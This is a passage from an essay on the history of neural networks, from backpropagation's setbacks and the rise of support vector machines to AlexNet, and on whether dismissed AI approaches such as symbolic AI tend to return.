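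Jeffrey Elman's work of 1990 and 1991 is harder to dismiss in that way, because he did not build the structure in. As Rogers and McClelland describe it, he trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence, giving it a copy of its previous hidden activity as a form of memory. The network learned to expect "likes" rather than "like" after "The man who owns dogs who chase cats", though nobody had given it any grammar.

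Today's language models are far larger networks that also learn by predicting the next word. They routinely distinguish who loves whom, even with invented names, so the objection was wrong about what networks can do, though it has held up better as a claim about what their design guarantees. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models that could name a celebrity's mother often couldn't name the celebrity when given the mother. Models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they can't reliably reverse one they have to recall from training. Their systematicity comes from exposure to an enormous amount of text, and it has gaps. Researchers still haven't settled whether training has produced something like a symbol system inside them.

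### Would small successes scale?

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a reply to the PDP group. They wrote that backpropagation is only an efficient way to compute a gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest. Following the gradient is a form of hill-climbing, and they said everyone in the field's early years knew that hill-climbing worked on easy problems but became impractical on large ones. Papert asked "Smart or stupid?" about the 2,232 trials for XOR. Rumelhart and colleagues' network had needed 45,200 trials to learn parity with four inputs, and Minsky and Papert said they couldn't tell whether that was good or bad without knowing why it took so many.

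DARPA's deputy director of research admitted that the agency's neural network programme was a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems, and that the theory was "not good enough" to support that belief. Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, thought neural networks might "go the way of perceptrons" once the hype faded.

Minsky and Papert turned out to be wrong on the main point. Language models have billions of weights, their training still relies on backpropagation, and making them bigger has generally made them better. But Minsky and Papert were right that parity is difficult, and gradient methods still struggle to learn the parity of a large, unknown set of inputs from examples alone. A language model can get round this by writing out the count one step at a time, which is much closer to the serial computation that Minsky and Papert contrasted with perceptrons in 1969.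 They were also right that success on four inputs was poor evidence of success on four thousand. For most of the 1990s, it seemed they might be right about the main point too.

### Why extra layers did not help

Problems appeared when researchers added layers. Each step back through a layer multiplies the deltas by the weights and by the slope of a unit's output curve, which for a logistic unit is never more than 0.25. In a chain with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 1, the delta shrinks by at least a factor of four at each layer. After ten layers, at most 0.25¹⁰ of it is left, or about one part in a million. With weights of 0.5, the limit is about one part in a billion.

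The last layers of such a network learn while the first ones hardly change, so the later layers must rely on features produced by the random starting weights. Larger weights don't reliably fix this, because they tend to push units toward 0 or 1, where the slope is close to zero (about 0.01 at an output of 0.99). Where the slopes stay high, the deltas can grow out of control. Networks like Elman's have the same problem over time, because a word ten steps back is in effect ten layers away.

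Geoffrey Hinton gave his explanation of the decline in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. He says that by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation because they believed it couldn't make good use of many layers. They were right that their deep networks didn't train, but he blames computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, which he calls a practical limitation rather than a theoretical one. He also says that researchers started their deep networks with weights that were too small, so the gradients died. Faster machines alone would not have fixed this, because researchers didn't yet know how to set the starting weights.

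### The rival that worked

The researchers who left had somewhere good to go. The support vector machine, whose leading proponent was Vladimir Vapnik, separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. It scores a new example x by comparing it with the training examples xᵢ:

score = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of example i, and the kernel K measures how similar two examples are. Training sets the constant b and the weights αᵢ, most of which usually end up at zero. The examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

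The choice of kernel allows curved boundaries with little extra computation. One simple kernel multiplies two images pixel by pixel, adds up the results and squares the total. This gives the same answer as comparing the images on every product of two pixels. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 300,000 such products, but the computer never has to list them. These products can solve XOR, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The product x₁x₂ replaces the hidden unit in the hand-built solution.

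Hinton calls support vector machines a clever reincarnation of perceptrons because they too have fixed features and one layer of adjustable weights. He is right that they can't learn several layers of representation, but in the 1990s deep networks mostly couldn't either. Support vector machines also had a respectable theory behind them. They had no local minima, so two people who trained one on the same data with the same settings got the same result.

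In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would have a theory explaining why big networks worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that nobody would be using them by 2005, and both men turned out to be wrong.

The two methods were often close in accuracy. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt compared published error rates on 10,000 handwritten digits in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

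| Method | Distortions added to the training images | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | Shifts, rotations and similar | 1.4% |
| Ordinary network, two layers | Shifts, rotations and similar | 1.1% |
| Improved support vector machine | Shifts, rotations and similar | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Shifts, rotations and similar | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Elastic, imitating a shaky hand | 0.4% |

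Neural networks held the record on this task at a time when researchers had largely lost interest in them. Simard and colleagues thought research had slowed because people believed training a network required "arcane black magic".

### How far did interest fall?

Most evidence for the second decline is recollection, but there are a few measurements. Simard and colleagues report that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, founded in 1987 during the surge, looked at which words in a paper's title correlated with acceptance. "Neural networks" correlated negatively and "support vector machines" positively. This shows which work was better regarded, but it does not prove prejudice, since the neural network papers may have been worse. Attitudes changed late. A blog post, *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), remarks that people at a leading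 machine learning conference were using the "once disreputable" word "neural" again.

Citations suggest a different trend. Cardon and colleagues compared about 106,000 publications on connectionist topics with 66,000 on symbolic ones, and found that the connectionist side became clearly dominant from the mid-1990s, just when networks were supposedly in decline. The two results are compatible because neural networks were losing to newer statistical methods among machine learning specialists while gaining on symbolic AI almost everywhere else. The citation count covers every science, so it includes engineers and others who simply used networks as a tool. It also compares networks with symbolic AI, which was shrinking, and includes support vector machines in neither group.

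Neural networks were also in commercial use. Hinton mentions credit card fraud detection. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, describes a cheque reader that used convolutional networks and processed several million cheques a day.

Psychologists had less reason to leave, because a small network that makes human-like mistakes can be more useful to them than a large one that makes none. In 1991 Martha Farah and McClelland built a model to explain why some people with brain damage lose their knowledge of animals but keep their knowledge of tools. The model had visual units for how things look and other units for what they do, with no separate store for animals. Animals relied more on the visual units. When Farah and McClelland damaged those units, the model lost even non-visual facts about animals, because too little of each pattern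 was left to bring back the rest.

Psychologists also found a use for one of the networks' worst faults, that learning new material could erase what a network had already learned. In 1995 McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the brain avoids this by having two memory systems, a fast one for particular events and a slow one for general knowledge. Interest in the networks slumped later in psychology. French dates this slump to the 2000s, when many modellers turned to Bayesian methods, which describe thinking as reasoning with probabilities.

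### Two views from the middle of the story

Olazaran finished his thesis in 1991, near the peak of the boom. He thought the future of the field was hard to predict, but was sure that this time the controversy would not end "with the rejection of one of the contending positions". He expected networks and symbolic AI to coexist, and did not predict in his account that the next serious challenge to networks would come from statistics.

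Nilsson published his history of AI in 2010, near the end of the second decline. He puts "Brain-Style Computation" in a chapter called "Controversies and Alternative Paradigms", along with behaviour-based robots and simulated evolution. Neural networks get one of seven sections in his machine learning chapter, while Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models and not neural networks, get their own chapter. The headings of his final part, on modern AI and its future, include chess, driverless cars and human-level AI, but not neural networks. Headings are weak evidence of what an author expects, but Nilsson had built neural networks in the 1960s and had no obvious reason to slight them.

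## Does the episode show that dismissed approaches return?

Two years after Nilsson published his history, a neural network won the best-known contest in computer vision by a wide margin, and within a few years networks had taken over most of AI. People with unpopular views about AI often point to this reversal. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Most experts dismissed neural networks.
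2. They were wrong to do so on the evidence they had.
3. What returned later was the same approach.
4. The case is typical enough to guide expectations about other dismissed approaches.

Few people who use the argument state all four. The shortest version relies on one person's record. Climateer Invest's *He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years* (2025) reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal profile of Yann LeCun, whose headline continued "Now He Thinks Everyone Is Wrong". As a graduate student in the 1980s, LeCun had trouble finding an adviser because nobody else was studying his topic. He now argues that reaching human-level AI with bigger language models is "just not going to happen", as he put it in an interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. NYU (2026) reports that in January 2026 he urged a shift to systems that better understand the physical world. LeCun wants a different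 kind of neural network, so he isn't calling for an abandoned approach to return. The headline implies that readers should believe him because he was right against the majority before.

In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) compares machine learning to steam power, which transformed the world for some two hundred years but turned out to be wrong for aeroplanes. He thinks neural networks may also reach their limits, and that work on successors has to start now because new technologies take decades to mature. One of his examples is neural networks themselves, which he traces from the first mathematical neurons of 1943 to the breakthrough of 2012. His argument supports working on alternatives, but the successor could be something entirely new rather than a dismissed approach.

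Supporters of symbolic AI say its comeback has already begun. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, March 2026) called combinations of neural networks and symbolic methods the most promising path for AI. Marcus (May 2026), a psychologist and long-time critic of deep learning, described AI companies' use of symbolic tools as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

The historian Lorraine Daston draws a milder lesson from the history of science: "the current reigning orthodoxy in science is not without alternatives". Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog apply this lesson to machine learning in *The Missing Interdiscipline*. One example is enough to support Daston's claim, but expecting a particular alternative to win requires much more evidence.

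### Were the experts wrong?

Most experts dismissed neural networks, but at different times. AI researchers dropped them in the late 1960s and machine learning specialists in the 1990s, though many engineers and psychologists kept using them through that second decline.

The researchers who stopped working on neural networks in the 1960s had a good reason, because nobody knew how to train two layers of weights. The mistake was to treat a limit of the training methods of the time as a limit of multilayer networks.

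The decisive experiment was similarly out of reach in the 1990s. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. By a rough calculation, a mid-1990s workstation doing 100 million operations a second would have needed about 160 years. AlexNet's training set of 1.2 million labelled photographs did not exist yet either.

Still, the low standing of neural networks at machine learning conferences around 2000 is harder to defend than the decision to leave the field in 1965. Sceptics in the 1990s could expect much faster machines, because computing power had been doubling about every two years, or a thousandfold in twenty years. They couldn't know whether running larger networks on those machines would produce better results, but they had already seen convolutional networks succeed at reading cheques and handwritten digits.

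### Was it the same approach?

The return took about six years. In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov found a way to train the first layers of a deep network, which otherwise hardly learn. They trained one layer at a time, without labels, to reconstruct its own input, then used its output as the data for the next layer. This "pre-training" gave every layer a sensible starting point, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network using the labels. On the standard test of handwritten digits, the pre-trained network had an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 1.4% for support vector machines and 1.6% for networks that started from random weights.

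Pre-training revived interest in deep networks, but it turned out to be unnecessary. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and three colleagues in Switzerland trained ordinary networks on the same digits with plain backpropagation. They used a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games that does many simple calculations at once, which made training roughly 40 times faster. Their best network had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, and was trained on freshly distorted images in every pass. It misclassified 0.35% of the test digits. Its units used a steeper curve than the logistic one, which helped keep the deltas from vanishing as they passed back through the layers, but LeCun had already recommended that curve in the 1990s.

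Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton then built AlexNet for the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got an image right if the correct category was among its five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15%, and the runner-up's was 26%. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, almost everyone in the next year's contest used neural networks.

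| Feature | The 1986 volumes | AlexNet (2012) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training method | Backpropagation | Backpropagation |
| Source of the hidden features | Learned from examples | Learned from examples |
| Same weights at every position | In the experiment with T and C | In five convolutional layers |
| Output of a hidden unit | Logistic curve | Zero if the sum is negative, otherwise the sum itself |
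| Layers of adjustable weights | Usually one or two | Eight |
| Number of weights | 211,600 in the past-tense model | About 60 million |
| Training examples | 4 for XOR, 420 for the past tense | 1.2 million |
| Protection against memorising | Rarely any | Altered images, and random silencing of units during training |

The new type of unit matters because its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so it passes deltas back without shrinking them as logistic units do.

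Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* calls the events of 2012 to 2015 the second resurrection of neural networks and credits it to faster processing rather than fundamentally new insights. Cireşan's result supports that view. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, gives more credit to new designs, such as the transformer, which underlies today's language models. But he also sees modern networks as "bringing the connectionist programme to fruition".

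Whether an approach seems to have returned depends on how broadly one describes it. Nobody revived Rosenblatt's randomly wired association units, but machines that learn from examples never went away, since support vector machines do that too. A more useful test is whether the rejected claim turned out to be right. Minsky and Papert doubted that multilayer networks would be fruitful, while the PDP group claimed that such networks could learn their own features. The PDP group was right, and AlexNet worked because it learned its own features. So the approach did return, though mostly without the psychology. AlexNet's designers wanted to win at image recognition and did not offer the network as a theory of how people see.

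### Cheap computing or the right chip?

Two essays explain reversals like this one, and they suggest different candidates for the next comeback. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion with massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. On this view, neural networks returned because they could use more computing power, which hand-written rules can't do, so those rules won't return.

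Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, puts more weight on luck. She argues that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and that good ideas can look like failures when they don't. Ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does, while the popular programming language LISP was well suited to symbolic AI. Neural networks did not succeed until researchers could run them on graphics processors, which other people had developed for games. Hooker compares two systems that did the same image task. A Google team used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and a year later another team used only two, plus four graphics processors.

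That comparison also supports Sutton, because the 16,000 ordinary cores did work. Without graphics processors, deep learning would still have arrived, though probably later and at greater cost.

The disagreement matters more for approaches that are out of favour today. Hooker warns that chips designed for today's networks make it harder to try anything else. Her example is the capsule network, which Hinton's group introduced in 2017 to help networks handle rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about systems that generate text by gradually refining noise, but this is a weaker example because these systems also run well on graphics processors. If Hooker is right, more good ideas may be going unrecognised than before, but they will also be harder to revive.

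Hooker also points out that a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once, so a single missing piece can prevent it. This makes one failure weak evidence against an idea. But it also makes a comeback less likely, because supplying one missing piece doesn't help if others are still missing.

### What happened to the other alternatives?

Steam cars and electric cars both lost out to petrol cars around 1900. Brooks uses them to show how steam lost its lead, but they also show that only some discarded technologies return. Electric cars have come back and steam cars have not, so someone who knew only about electric cars would wrongly conclude that discarded technologies return. People likewise retell the story of neural networks because the networks succeeded. Brooks said in MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* that "Science works by most people throwing away their careers."

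A fairer test starts from a list made before the outcome was known. Nilsson put the PDP group in a chapter on alternatives, where he also described four other approaches that had challenged mainstream AI.

| Approach | Main idea | Nilsson's view | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzy logic | Statements can be partly true | Useful, especially in control systems | Still used in control, marginal in AI |
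| Behaviour-based robots | Layers of simple reactions, with no central model of the world | Far from matching even an elephant | Influential, but mostly displaced by trained networks |
| Dynamical systems | Thought is continuous change, described by equations | Limited to very simple tasks | A minority view of the mind, though networks use some of the mathematics |
| Genetic algorithms | Breed solutions by mutation, mixing and selection | Work well on some kinds of problem | Used for optimisation, with a partial return alongside language models |
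| Neural networks | Learn by changing connection weights | Had led to many new applications | Dominant |

Fuzzy logic shows that an approach can stay in use without making a comeback. If "John is tall" is true to degree 0.7 and "John is fast" to degree 0.4, then "John is tall and fast" is true to degree 0.4, the smaller of the two. Nilsson mentions a dishwasher that used fuzzy rules to choose its cycle. Such rules are still a convenient way to write a controller, but few AI researchers expect them to lead to general intelligence.

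It is harder to say what happened to Brooks's own approach, though his emphasis on the physical world has lasted better than his design. Genghis, his six-legged robot, walked over rough ground using layers of circuits, each able to override the one below. He later co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*, credits him with laying the foundations of modern robotics AI. But New Savanna's *How come no one mentions Rodney Brooks in the LLM debates?* (2026) criticizes the absence of his layered design from current discussion. Companies now train humanoid robots with neural networks and large amounts of human movement data, and Brooks thinks they are taking the wrong approach, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*.

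Among other dismissed approaches, simulated evolution has come closest to returning as neural networks did. In the 1990s John Koza evolved computer programs by changing them at random, swapping parts between the better ones and keeping the best. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which also keeps and recombines the best programs but has a language model write the changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve's procedure resembles Koza's, but most of its ability comes from the language model.

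Koza's work is also a problem for Sutton's explanation. Koza's method was general and based on search, and from 1999 he ran it on a cluster of 1,000 processors, but it did not become the dominant approach in AI. The ability to use more computing may be necessary for a dismissed approach to return, but it isn't enough.

Of the five approaches on this list, one made a full comeback and another made a partial one. Even if the five were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The sample isn't random, because Nilsson listed approaches that people still remembered in 2010. That leaves out those that had disappeared completely, which probably makes comebacks look too common. But some of the other four may still make a full comeback.

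In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) finds a more regular pattern, in which early success leads to criticism and then disappointment about every thirty years, starting in 1958. Two earlier rounds are very little evidence for a cycle, and the third round of criticism, which he dates from 2018, has not led to a decline in neural networks.

### Is a proof checker a comeback for symbolic AI?

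Symbolic AI is now the best-known approach that the field has turned away from, and proof checkers are among the best evidence that it is returning. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A language model can write a proof, use Lean to find which step failed, and try again. In 2024 Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, which, together with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

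Lean is symbolic AI in that it manipulates explicit symbols by rules, but it has a much smaller job than the early symbolic programs. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes the steps of a proof and Lean checks them. The Logic Theorist of the 1950s searched for proofs itself, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Its designers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, later claimed that symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Mathematicians and chip designers had also used proof checkers for decades before AlphaProof, so these tools had never fallen out of use.

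AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google DeepMind system, is a harder case. A symbolic program makes the deductions, and a neural network suggests an extra point or line when the program gets stuck. The combined system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Shiven Sinha and colleagues later solved 21 of the same 30 with symbolic methods alone. In this narrow field, symbolic AI does much of the reasoning, and people who gave up on it were too hasty.

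Marcus claims more broadly that symbolic tools "have to be part of the solution". His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* offers some evidence, a study in which neural networks that control robots solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, but failed as the number of rings grew. But in 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by writing ordinary prose, without a proof checker. His claim is also hard to test because, as Scientific American notes, the definition of neurosymbolic AI is blurry. If the term covers any network that calls a calculator or runs a program, neurosymbolic AI was bound to succeed.

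AlexNet relied on the idea that critics of multilayer networks had rejected. Symbolic AI was a rival programme because it held that people can write down the knowledge an intelligent system needs, and most language models that use the proof checker Lean don't rely on that idea. Cyc, the largest attempt to write that knowledge down, had 24.5 million hand-written rules by 2017 and was still far from general intelligence. Proof checkers have become more important in AI as a useful part of a neural approach, but symbolic AI has so far not come back as a rival to that approach.

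### When is it reasonable to give up?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that a failing research programme can recover, so it isn't irrational to stay with it. He called a programme progressive while it correctly predicts new facts and degenerating when its supporters only patch it after each failure. One of his examples was the chemist William Prout's 1815 proposal that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at about 35.5 times the weight of hydrogen, and most eventually gave up on the idea. In the twentieth century, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. As with neural networks, inadequate methods caused much of the trouble, because chemists had no way to separate the two kinds of atom.

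Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, replied that this gives no rule for when to quit. If it is reasonable to wait ten years for a programme to recover, it may be just as reasonable to wait another ten. Lakatos answered that people may back a risky programme as long as they are honest about its record, and that journals and funders may refuse to support them. This is sensible advice about honesty, but it still doesn't say when to quit. Supporters of neural networks in 1975 and of fuzzy logic in 2005 could both have admitted a poor record and carried on, and a student could not have used Lakatos's rule to choose between the two approaches.
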